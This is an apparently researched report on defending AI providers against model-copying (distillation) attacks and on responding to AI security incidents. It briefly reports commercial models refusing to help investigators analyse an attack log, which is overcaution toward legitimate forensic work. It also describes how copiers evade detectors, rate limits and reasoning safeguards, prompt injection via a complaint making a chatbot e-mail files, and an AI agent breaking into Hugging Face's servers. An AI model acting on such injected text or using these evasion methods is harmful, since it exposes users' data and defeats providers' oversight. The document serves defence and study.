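Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this kind of calculation to copy models on Amazon's and BigML's platforms, which let customers train a model and sell its predictions. Copying one logistic regression model on Amazon's platform took 650 queries and just over a minute. They also tested withholding confidence scores as a defense, and found that extraction took more queries but remained possible.

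Modern language models have far too many weights for anyone to solve for them all in this way. But Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer from each of two models that OpenAI was selling, for less than $20 in queries. A language model chooses its next word, or piece of a word, by scoring every entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. It computes these scores from a much shorter internal list of numbers, using one large table of weights. The length of the list limits how the scores can vary, so someone who collects enough sets of scores can work out that length and, up to a change of coordinates, the table itself.

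OpenAI's interface showed only the few highest scores, but customers could raise or lower any word's score, which let the researchers read the rest one by one. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. OpenAI, for example, stopped letting customers' adjustments affect the probabilities it reported. The recovered table was only the model's final layer, so most of the model remained secret.

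Companies that copy language models today have little need for scores, because they can train on the text of the answers. The student (the model in training) can imitate a worked solution to a programming problem step by step. Grading tasks can also expose a model's abilities. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced models, describes how copiers ask a model to grade an answer and explain its whole method. The explanation shows the model's criteria for quality, how it finds errors and how it weighs different considerations.

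A grade without an explanation is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that had Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from its scores. A provider could prevent this leak only by refusing to grade anything, but many honest customers use language models for grading.

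### Rate limits as a budget

If each answer leaks a little, the provider can limit the number of answers. Most providers cap how many requests an account can make in a minute or a day. Against someone with many accounts, the cap sets a budget:

requests available = accounts × limit per account per day × days

A cap of 100 queries a day per account can greatly slow an attacker with one account. If finding an input that fools a model takes 1,000 queries, the attacker will need ten days. With ten accounts, the attacker will need only one day.

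Copying a language model takes far more requests, but the organisations that do it also have far more accounts. The 151 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign averaged about 1.6 million a day over three months. That would take about 1,640 accounts at a limit of 1,000 requests a day per account, or about 16,400 at a limit of 100. In February, Anthropic had already found a single proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, enough to get around even the lower limit. An honest programmer whose coding agent sends hundreds of requests in an afternoon would notice the lower limit immediately.

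The reported campaigns differ widely in how heavily they used each account. The figures for a campaign against OpenAI come from Johnson (2026), *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, and the other figures come from Anthropic. The last column shows average requests per account per day.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
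| Against Claude, attributed to Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Against Claude, attributed to Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Customers' requests forwarded to Claude, attributed to Moonshot AI | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Against OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 days | About 2 |

These are averages, and some accounts probably did much more than others. But 860 requests a day is one every 100 seconds, which a heavy user of a coding agent could reach. A limit somewhat below that would have slowed the peak or forced the operators to obtain more accounts. In the OpenAI case, each user sent about four requests in two days, so no limit that a paying customer would tolerate would have helped. The number of suspicious users grew to 15,000 by 28 July, when, according to Johnson, OpenAI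 said it had fully disrupted the operation.

Per-account limits are only as strong as the checks on opening accounts. They work well against a lone attacker, and they cap the charges when somebody steals an API key. To limit a large copying campaign, the provider would have to recognise which accounts are under common control and apply one limit to the whole group.

Providers can also make attempts more expensive. On 24 September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of honest requests, as 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic also sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Charging discourages repeated experiments, at least when operators pay with their own money instead of using stolen cards and keys that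 bill somebody else.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is usually more useful than the answer for training a copy, because it shows the copy how to reach the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore withhold the full text. Claude gives customers a summary, which may describe how the model compared two ways of fixing a bug and chose one, but leave out the many attempts before that choice.

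许 reports that Anthropic tested how well a student model learns from summaries of another model's reasoning. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while a student trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The 8.6-point difference is substantial, but a model that can solve more than 70% of these problems is still a capable programmer, so stolen conversations keep some of their value even when the reasoning is summarised.

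Even when its reasoning is withheld from the customer, a model needs that reasoning to continue a task in a long conversation. The customer's software therefore receives it in a protected form, which it can send back with the next request but cannot read. Outsiders still extracted hidden reasoning from both companies' models in 2026, after which OpenAI fixed the flaw and Anthropic added further protections. OpenAI says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators did not break its encryption or get into stored conversations.

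Anthropic's main new protection is "preserved thinking", which it introduced with Claude Fable 5.1. Normally, a developer's software can rewrite any part of a conversation before sending it back to the model. Under preserved thinking, new accounts on Anthropic's programming interface cannot change the instructions, tools or messages that come before a piece of Claude's reasoning. The rule covers accounts created after 31 August 2026, according to 许, and also applies to Claude Opus 5.5. Older accounts are exempt, which spares existing customers a sudden change but probably makes those accounts more attractive to proxy services.

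Anthropic has also strengthened its classifiers, programs that monitor traffic to detect and block attempts to extract a model's reasoning. They cover several of its main commercial models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

Hiding a model's reasoning to guard against copying also makes honest deployers more dependent on the provider when something goes wrong. If a bank's chatbot sends a customer's file to the wrong person, the bank's engineers will want to know why the model did it, but they have only a summary of its reasoning. The provider holds the full record.

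### How much the defences have achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, on "early evidence", that distillers harvest around 90% to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that the figure refers to reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words from the model's reasoning), and that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them.

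This is the best measurement so far of such defences in real use, and a fall of that size is hard to dismiss. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so if a campaign found a method that was harder to detect, the defences would appear to have worked. The figure also leaves out conversations that copiers buy from proxy services.

An attacker who gets a tenth of the data may still get more than a tenth of the benefit. Anthropic says its research found significant gains in a student model's coding, reasoning and use of tools from fewer exchanges than these campaigns harvested. One per cent of 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 million, ten times the roughly 150,000 that the company attributed to DeepSeek in February and considered serious enough to publicise.

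*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt. Researchers usually test a defence by distilling a student from the protected answers and measuring the student straight away. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a real attacker would probably go on to train the student with reinforcement learning. When they added this step, some defences that had looked effective failed. The protected answers only have to give the student a good start, because reinforcement learning can then supply much of what the defence removed.

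Javaheri and colleagues also found that simple attacks, using data that anyone can easily get from current interfaces, improved a student's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden text. They conclude that a defence is likely to be ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. If they are right, the 8.6-point drop that summaries caused in Anthropic's student's score may overstate the protection, since further training could close some of the gap. The fall in extracted reasoning tokens that Anthropic reported would also matter less, because copiers can partly do without those tokens.

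The two results are compatible. Copiers went to great trouble to get the full reasoning, which suggests that they valued it, and a student model that starts further behind needs more reinforcement learning, which takes time and computing power. Javaheri and colleagues think defences that examine batches of requests could work better than treating each answer separately. The rate-limit calculations similarly showed that the individual account was the wrong unit to consider.

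Stronger defences at one company may also send copiers elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, tried to distil the cyber abilities of Claude Fable and gave up because of its safeguards. Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there weaker. Anthropic therefore wants other developers and hosting platforms to adopt similar defences. But distillers are paying customers, as 许 notes, so companies have a commercial incentive not to block them. Anthropic says that refusing their trillions of tokens of traffic has cost it meaningful revenue.

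### Secretly altered answers

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI take a more aggressive approach, advising American AI companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that the copier gains less from them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the advice concerns requests that the provider is highly confident are malicious, and that the provider would not tell the user about the change.

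One argument for secrecy is that a refusal gives the copier useful information. Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to try to obtain Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority, and the company used the few methods that worked for a larger campaign. If the rejected requests had returned plausible but less useful text, the company would have had to work out which results were genuine. A copier can also switch accounts within seconds of seeing a block, but may spend weeks training on altered answers.

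However, copiers can check for such countermeasures, and the same advisory says that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality tests to detect them. The alteration must therefore be small enough to pass those tests but large enough to harm the student. Even then, the work of Javaheri and colleagues suggests that a student that learned from slightly damaged reasoning might recover through later training.

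The more serious objection is that some innocent people will receive altered answers. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier for extraction attempts wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of honest requests, but honest requests are very numerous. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and a classifier catches 90% of attempts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it will flag 900 attempts and 999 honest requests, so more than half of the flagged requests will be honest.

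A provider can reduce the problem by acting only when one account triggers several flags. This works if the errors are random, but they may not be. In February, Anthropic listed heavy volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts among the signs of distillation. A bank's chatbot sends the same long instructions with every customer's question, and a university group testing a grading method may submit thousands of nearly identical tasks. If a classifier wrongly flags such work as extraction once, it will probably do so repeatedly, and the repeated flags will make the provider more confident in the error.

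The harm to an innocent customer depends on the measure. If the provider blocks a request, the customer knows something is wrong and can complain, rephrase or use another model. They lose some time and, under Anthropic's current policy, the price of the request. A customer who receives a secretly altered answer has no reason to do any of this. A bank's chatbot might give wrong information about a loan, or a programmer might put faulty code into a product, and neither the bank nor the programmer would suspect the provider's anti-copying measures.

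Altering the answers sent to a correctly suspected account can still harm innocent people. The proxy network with 20,000 accounts mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers, so altering all of an account's answers would affect both. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One of Moonshot's customers was an engineer building an internal system for a large Chinese state-owned company, who had no way of knowing that Claude was answering. Altering the answers sent to Moonshot's accounts could have put errors into that system.

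Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make answers less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Summarised reasoning comes fairly close to that aim, because every customer gets the same treatment and the final answer stays intact. Preserved thinking requires some developers to update their software, but they can see what has changed. Secretly altering output is much harder to reconcile with the aim, and a visible block is better unless the provider has strong evidence about both the account and the particular request.

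A provider that alters answers should at least record which ones it changed and why. Otherwise, when a customer reports a harmful error, investigators may be unable to tell whether the model made a mistake, an attacker interfered with it, or the provider caused the error on purpose.

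## Detecting attacks and linking accounts to one operator

A provider has to notice an attack before it can slow, block or mislead the attacker. It can examine each request separately, compare a request with the account's earlier ones, or look for groups of accounts that behave as if one operator controls them. Examining more traffic together can reveal attacks that no single request would, but the provider then has to keep more records about honest customers.

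### Single requests

Classifiers check each request as it arrives and work well when the wording reveals an attack. Anthropic describes an attacker trying to copy Claude who told it to "translate" its previous reasoning into various languages, which few honest customers would have reason to do.

Most requests meant to copy a model are less conspicuous. In February, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that copiers had used. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". A management consultant might send the same prompt, and it became suspicious only because variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

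In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested two general-purpose detectors of unusual text on individual extraction queries. Given one extraction query and one honest query, the first detector would rate the extraction query as more suspicious 49.5% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the second would do so 70.1% of the time.

A stricter filter can catch more attacks, but it can also block more legitimate images. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) trained a filter on legitimate images and had it block any image that would be improbable among them. The filter caught 96.5% of the queries from one attack that generates its images from random noise, and all the queries from another attack. But it also blocked 17% of legitimate images, which few commercial services could tolerate. It would probably do little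 against someone who tries to copy a model by sending it ordinary photographs.

### The history of one account

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed comparing each query with the same customer's earlier ones. At the time, copiers often started with a few real images and made more by shifting the pixels by a fixed amount, to find where the model changed its answer. For a model that recognises handwritten digits, PRADA works as follows:

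1. The model assigns the new image to a class, such as "7".
2. PRADA measures the distance, pixel by pixel, between the new image and the most similar stored image from the same customer and class.
3. It adds this distance to a list. It also stores the new image, unless the image is very close to one already there.
4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops the extreme values and calculates how closely the rest follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The result, W, lies between 0 and 1, and 1 is a perfect fit.
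5. If W is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.95, PRADA raises an alarm.

An honest customer's images vary naturally, so the distances roughly form a bell curve. A copier's fixed shifts produce many nearly identical distances, which show up as spikes.

On the digit model, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 140 queries, soon after the attacks switched from real images to artificial ones, and had no false alarms. On a traffic-sign model, a threshold strict enough to catch every attack also caused many false alarms when a simulated car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

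A copier can hide the spikes by adding dummy queries that restore the bell curve, but Juuti and colleagues estimated that this takes at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself. Using several accounts is much easier, and they acknowledged that this would defeat PRADA. Schwarzer and colleagues found that PRADA detected 83% to 84% of 200 attack queries sent from one client, but none when the same number was spread over 100 clients. Each client then sent about two queries, far too few to compare with a bell curve.

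*Blacklight* (2020), another detector of this type, compares compact fingerprints of inputs to find near-duplicates, because someone searching for an image that fools a model typically tries many slight variations. It often detects such a search after a handful of queries. It does not detect someone trying to copy a model with queries that all differ substantially, since none of them are near-duplicates.

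Recent work has found further weaknesses in PRADA. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that newer copying attacks use natural images from unrelated collections, so the distances between their queries look normal. PRADA also works badly on text. When Liu and colleagues applied the original method to language-model queries, it flagged 51.6% of honest users and only 49.0% of attackers.

One detector ignores accounts and examines windows of 1,500 queries, which may come from one customer or many. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how much the window differs from past honest traffic. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest windows. It caught every window in which at least 25% of the queries were attacks, 93.7% of windows in which 10% were, and 59% of windows in which 5% were.

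An alarm from this detector indicates a problem in the window but does not identify the account responsible. The method also requires clean records of past traffic. When attack queries made up 5% of the supposedly honest reference data, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest windows.

### Signals that link accounts

A copier who spreads work over many accounts has to coordinate them, and the coordination can be visible. In February, Anthropic described DeepSeek accounts that sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods. The work seemed to be divided among the accounts so that each carried less traffic, much as a load balancer divides requests among servers. Anthropic concluded that this "load balancing" was probably meant to increase throughput, improve reliability and avoid detection.

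Every linking signal has innocent explanations, and a careful operator can avoid most of them:

| Signal | Why one operator might produce it | Innocent explanation | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared payment method | A separate card for each account costs money and effort | An employer pays for its staff | Virtual or stolen cards |
| Synchronised timing | One program distributes the work | Scheduled jobs, or a deadline shared by a class | Random delays |
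| Repeated prompt template | One program writes the requests | Popular software sends the same instructions for all its users | Rewording, or adding ordinary questions |
| Shared network address | The accounts run from the same servers | An office, campus or VPN | Rented home connections |
| Maximum use from the first day | The operator expects a ban and uses the account while it lasts | A company launches a finished product | A gradual start |

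A long, distinctive template is often the strongest of these signals, because two people are unlikely to write the same one independently. In the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, the operators' software added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before it answered. A template is much weaker evidence if people can copy it from a public website.

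The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach maximum use, and comparing the number of subscriptions with the amount of use. A subscription shared by a team of developers may show more activity than one person could plausibly produce. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies also list similar registration details and frequent switching between models as signs of copying. They add that some operators now automatically remove identifying metadata before requests reach the provider.

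### Finding a group from its questions alone

Even if an operator disguises its payment cards, addresses and devices, the provider can still examine its queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how much those queries reveal by inserting 50 simulated model-copying accounts into a public log of real chatbot conversations. Each account sent about as many queries as an ordinary user, so volume alone would not expose it.

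Khilar's detectors summarise the topics of each account, compare them with the previous four weeks of traffic, and look for a group of accounts whose topics depart from normal together. In 17 weeks of data not used to design them, three such detectors caught campaigns based on a standard set of mathematics questions in 86% to 100% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that examined accounts separately had caught almost none.

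When half of each account's queries were ordinary questions, two of the three detectors caught nothing. The third still caught the campaign in 50% to 96% of weeks, because it compares only the direction in which accounts differ from normal. Adding ordinary questions makes that difference smaller but doesn't change its direction.

Honest users also coordinate, which limits all these methods. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. A campaign can be detected only if it stands out more than the most distinctive honest group that week. The three detectors respond to coordinated changes of topic, whatever the purpose, so when Khilar simulated an honest team running a mathematics benchmark from ten accounts, they flagged the team in 87% to 100% of weeks.

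An operator can also start slowly, so that the detector learns to treat the campaign as normal traffic. This reduced the best detector's success from 98% to 32%. The detectors also depended on copying accounts being common. Such accounts made up 14% to 50% of those examined in the main tests, but fifty among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable when the share was 2.5% or below.

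Evading detection usually reduced what the copier gained. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign, and the campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one did. This result comes from one small model and one mathematics test, and it assumes that copiers have to invent natural-looking questions. A copier with its own customers could forward their real questions instead, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of doing. If forwarded questions look just like those from other customers, no detector that uses only the questions can separate them.

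Questions are much more useful when combined with other evidence. When Khilar gave the method 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found enough of the rest to bring the total identified to between 96% and 100%, although the test assumed that the campaign's size was known. A few accounts linked by reused payment cards could therefore help a provider find a much larger group.

Khilar also proposes an active test, in which the provider slows a suspected group at random times and checks whether its work moves to other accounts. In simulations, the test exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but it took twelve weeks. An honest team with automatic backup accounts also triggered it 82% to 98% of the time.

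### How many flagged accounts are guilty

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, close to the roughly 24,000 that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories in February. A detector that catches 99% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 24,750 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 legitimate ones. Only about 20% of the 124,500 flagged accounts would be fraudulent.

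False positives outnumber true positives, as they did with flagged extraction requests, because there are 399 honest accounts for every fraudulent one. Reviewing each flagged account for ten minutes would take 20,750 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person.

A second signal can help enormously. The effect is easiest to calculate with odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of fraudulent accounts flagged ÷ share of honest accounts flagged)

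The odds that an account is fraudulent start at 1 to 399. A flag from this detector multiplies them by 99 (99% divided by 1%), which gives about 1 to 4. If another signal has the same error rates and is independent, a flag from both raises the odds to about 25 to 1. Flagging only the accounts that both signals flag would catch about 24,500 fraudulent accounts and about 1,000 honest ones.

Independence means that an honest account that triggers one signal is no more likely than any other honest account to trigger the other. Linking signals rarely meet this condition. Suppose the detector looks for shared payment cards, and the provider adds a check for shared network addresses. Colleagues whose employer pays with one card often work in the same office. If 60% of the honest accounts flagged for their cards also share an address, the address check removes less than half of the errors:

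| What the provider requires | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Guilty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared card | 24,750 | 99,750 | 20% |
| Two independent signals | About 24,500 | About 1,000 | 96% |
| Shared card and shared address, often found together | About 24,500 | 59,850 | 29% |

A bank that opens 500 accounts for its staff in one morning could trigger all five linking signals. It would pay with one card, connect from one network, give everyone the same template and start using the accounts heavily on the same day. One innocent decision explains all five signals, but an investigator who counted them as separate pieces of evidence would be almost certain of a crime, and the provider might then ban all 500 people.

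Signals also fail together, because a competent proxy service supplies clean cards, separate addresses and staggered sign-ups as a package. A provider that requires several signals will therefore tend to miss the most careful operators. It can reduce both missed operators and false links between honest customers by choosing signals with different causes, such as the source of the payment and the content of the requests, and by checking whether a known business could explain the whole pattern. It should also measure how often the signals occur together among customers it knows to be honest, instead of multiplying their individual error rates.

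### What to record, and how long to keep it

A provider can compare accounts only by using the records it has kept. For each account, it needs the registration, payment and identity-check details, including later changes. For each request, it needs the time, account, API key, network address, model and amount of text. To compare templates or topics, it also needs the text itself or a fingerprint made from it. A bank that runs a chatbot on a rented model has to record for itself which of its customers sent each request.

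The text of prompts and answers is the most sensitive part of the records, and zero-retention contracts bar the provider from keeping it for many business customers. The provider can usually still compare payments and timing, but it can't search past requests for a repeated template. In June 2026, Anthropic overrode these contracts for its most capable models and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. A system that deletes each request immediately after checking it can't detect that pattern.

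Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Some have strict rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that the company planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The customer stores the logs in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse and alerts the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention.

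This arrangement suits a bank whose key has been stolen, since the bank wants to catch the thief. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because the alert then goes to the suspect. Separate stores may also make it harder to link activity across customers.

OpenAI is testing a different approach called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions while preserving zero retention, and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. That signal may be enough to justify closing an account, but it would give an investigator much less information than the conversations themselves.

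Logs can also be split among companies. When a customer uses Claude's covered models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's agent platform, Anthropic says the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. So a campaign that uses both platforms and Anthropic's own interface leaves records with three companies.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to have a lawful basis for processing personal data and to keep it no longer than their purpose requires. Network addresses linked to accounts normally count as personal data. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't justify keeping every conversation indefinitely in case one becomes useful.

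Thirty days is short compared with some campaigns. In Khilar's earlier data, a test designed to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 1% typically took 15 weeks to detect a campaign padded with ordinary questions. A provider could delete the conversations to protect customers' privacy and keep weekly scores to preserve the statistical evidence. But by the time the test raised an alarm, the text from the first weeks would be gone unless another system had flagged it.

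### What a link proves

Payment cards and network addresses mostly point to whoever set up the accounts, while prompt templates point to whoever wrote the requests. These are usually the same organisation for an ordinary customer, but often different ones in a proxy service.

In February, Anthropic described a proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts. An investigator who linked those accounts through shared payment cards would be right that one operator controlled them, but wrong to treat the ordinary customers' requests as copying. Similarly, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent requests through some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools. Attributing every request in those pools to Alibaba would have overstated Alibaba's campaign and hidden the other two companies' requests.

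Shared payments and synchronised traffic are good evidence that one operator controls a group of accounts, but that operator may be a proxy service reselling access to many customers. Investigators may not be able to tell a reseller from someone copying a model by how evenly traffic is spread over the accounts, because both have the same reasons to balance it. To separate a proxy service's customers, investigators have to group the requests within each account by template, subject and timing.

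None of these links reveals the operator's name. The home connection may belong to a stranger, and if the shared card was stolen, the name on it is another victim's.

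## Containing an incident and preserving the evidence

After a provider or deployer finds suspicious requests, somebody has to stop the attack and save the evidence of how it worked. These aims often conflict because many ways of stopping an attack erase that evidence.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is a detailed guide to handling both. It adapts NIST's general guidance on computer security incidents, SP 800-61r3, which NIST revised in 2025. The older guidance set out a sequence of steps, while the current version describes six functions:

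| Function | What it involves | Example for a bank with a support chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Setting policies and assigning authority | Decide who may switch the chatbot off |
| Identify | Listing systems and their risks | Record every document store and tool the chatbot uses |
| Protect | Putting safeguards in place | Limit the chatbot to the current customer's account |
| Detect | Watching for attacks | Flag unusual tool calls |
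| Respond | Containing the attack and removing its cause | Revoke a leaked key |
| Recover | Restoring the service | Test the repaired chatbot and relaunch it |

### Who may switch a model off

In the framework's sample division of duties, the incident commander alone is accountable for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out the decision, legal and compliance staff advise on it, and communications staff are told. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends deciding in advance who has the authority to disable a model or return to an earlier one. An engineer who sees a chatbot leaking files outside working hours shouldn't have to work out whom to ask.

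The sample assumes that one organisation controls the whole system. A bank that rents its model can disconnect its own chatbot, but it can't withdraw the model or restore an older version. The provider can do both and also suspend the bank's key. If several of the bank's applications share that key, suspending it would stop all of them, and the provider may not know what they do.

Responsibility for an AI incident can be unclear even inside one company. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a guide on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, identifies at least four owners: the security team, the AI platform team, the application's owner and the privacy or legal office. It warns that nobody will respond unless the company has already decided who does what.

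### Stopping the attack in steps

Hidden instructions in a customer's complaint could make a bank's chatbot e-mail other customers' files to an outsider. Switching the chatbot off would stop the attack, but customers would lose the service. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend preparing measures of increasing severity for each system, so that responders can choose the mildest one that works.

The bank could start with an emergency filter that blocks the wording of the instructions, or a lower limit on requests. Both are quick, but an attacker can get round a filter by rewording the instructions, and a lower limit only slows the leak. Disabling the e-mail tool is more effective because it stops the chatbot from sending files to anyone, while still letting it answer questions. This is only possible if engineers can disconnect one tool within minutes without rebuilding the application. If the attacker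 has stolen a key, the bank also has to revoke it and issue a new one.

The right containment measure depends on where the attack entered. In the framework's sample plan for prompt injection, responders suspend the user's session if the injected instructions came from a user. If the instructions came from a document the system looked up, responders filter the document, rank it lower or remove it. If someone planted them in the agent's configuration, responders take the agent offline.

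Returning to an earlier model helps if an attacker has poisoned the current model's training data. It does little against malicious instructions in a document, since the earlier model will read the same document. It also fails if the earlier model was also poisoned, which is a real possibility when the effects take months to appear.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts public models and datasets, responded after an AI agent broke into its internal systems in July 2026. The agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that was processing it, then collected credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses that had let the code run, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alarms so that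 a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Rebuilding a machine removes any hidden access the attacker left behind, but it also erases the machine's memory and disk. Hugging Face could still reconstruct the attack because it had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it analysed with AI agents in hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Meghnagi and colleagues advise organisations to have a model they can run themselves ready before they need it.

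### Repairing and testing before relaunch

Containing an incident does not remove its cause. If the cause is a planted document in the index that a chatbot searches, the organisation can delete the document and rebuild the index. Poisoned training data is harder to deal with, because the model's weights already reflect it. The organisation has to return to a clean version of the model or retrain it on trusted data.

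The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that users' inputs may become training data, and recommends recording which inputs went into which training set. Without that record, a bank that trains its chatbot on past conversations could include the attacker's text in the next version's training data.

The framework calls for retrying the original attack, testing security more widely, and checking performance and fairness before relaunch. The service then returns in phases, under closer monitoring than usual. Meghnagi and colleagues add that every repair needs regression testing, which means re-running a fixed set of ordinary and hostile requests. New instructions or extra training can change the model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to the attack.

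Repeating the attack once isn't enough to show that a repair worked, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next. Suppose the hidden instructions worked in 10% of attempts before the repair. Even if the repair did nothing, 20 independent attempts would all fail about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Testers would need 29 failures in a row to bring this probability below 5%, and 44 to bring it below 1%. These tests also cover only one wording of the attack.

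### How containment destroys evidence

Under the framework, responders should make forensic copies, including the model's weights and the state of its document store, before they contain an attack. The containment measures it lists include resetting a chatbot's memory and purging its conversation history. A responder in a hurry may take these steps before making the copies.

The framework's sample plans do not consistently preserve evidence. In the plan for prompt injection, responders may remove a document before they alert the security team, and no step saves a copy. The plan for attacks on an agent's memory is better because analysts receive a snapshot of the memory before anyone deletes the malicious entries.

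| Measure | What it may destroy | What to save first |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a server | Everything in its memory | A copy of the memory |
| Purging conversations | The attacker's text and the model's replies | An export with times and account names |
| Removing a document | The hidden instructions and signs of who added them | The document and its upload record |
| Rolling back a model | The altered weights | The weights and their settings |
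| Blocking an account | The chance to observe what its operator does next | Account details and recent requests |

Copying takes time, and the attack may continue meanwhile. In the bank's case, a good compromise would be to disable the e-mail tool at once but leave the chatbot's memory and documents untouched until somebody has copied them. If the chatbot were revealing files in its ordinary answers, however, the bank would have to stop the answers first and accept that it might lose some evidence.

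According to the framework's section on forensics, investigators should be able to retrieve the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model), the user's prompts, the settings and the raw output. They need the raw output because the model may not produce it again, even from identical input. They also need records of every call to an outside tool and the logs of connected web servers and databases. Since nobody can keep everything, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends deciding during system design what to retain.

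Attackers can target the AI tools that investigators use. A log of a prompt injection contains the injected instructions, so an AI assistant that summarises the log might follow them. Investigators can reduce this risk by running these tools in an isolated environment.

The section suggests questions about what happened, such as whether the attacker bypassed safeguards or whether the output contained sensitive information. Attribution gets much less attention. Elsewhere, the framework lists "actor identification" and a comparison with known threats among the tasks of an investigation, but doesn't explain how to do either.

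### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with a computer's memory and ending with its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a similar order of volatility for AI systems:

| Order | Evidence | Why investigators may not get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's working state in the memory of its processors | New work overwrites it within or between requests |
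| 2 | The full text the model read for one request, including retrieved documents | It usually vanishes after the request unless the system logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only a recording that is already running can capture them |
| 4 | The state of the server and agent software in ordinary memory | A restart erases it, and current tools read it poorly |
| 5 | Logs of requests and answers | The organisation may never have kept them |
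| 6 | The document store | It changes as people add and remove files |
| 7 | The agent's saved actions and long-term memory | Some systems don't record them |
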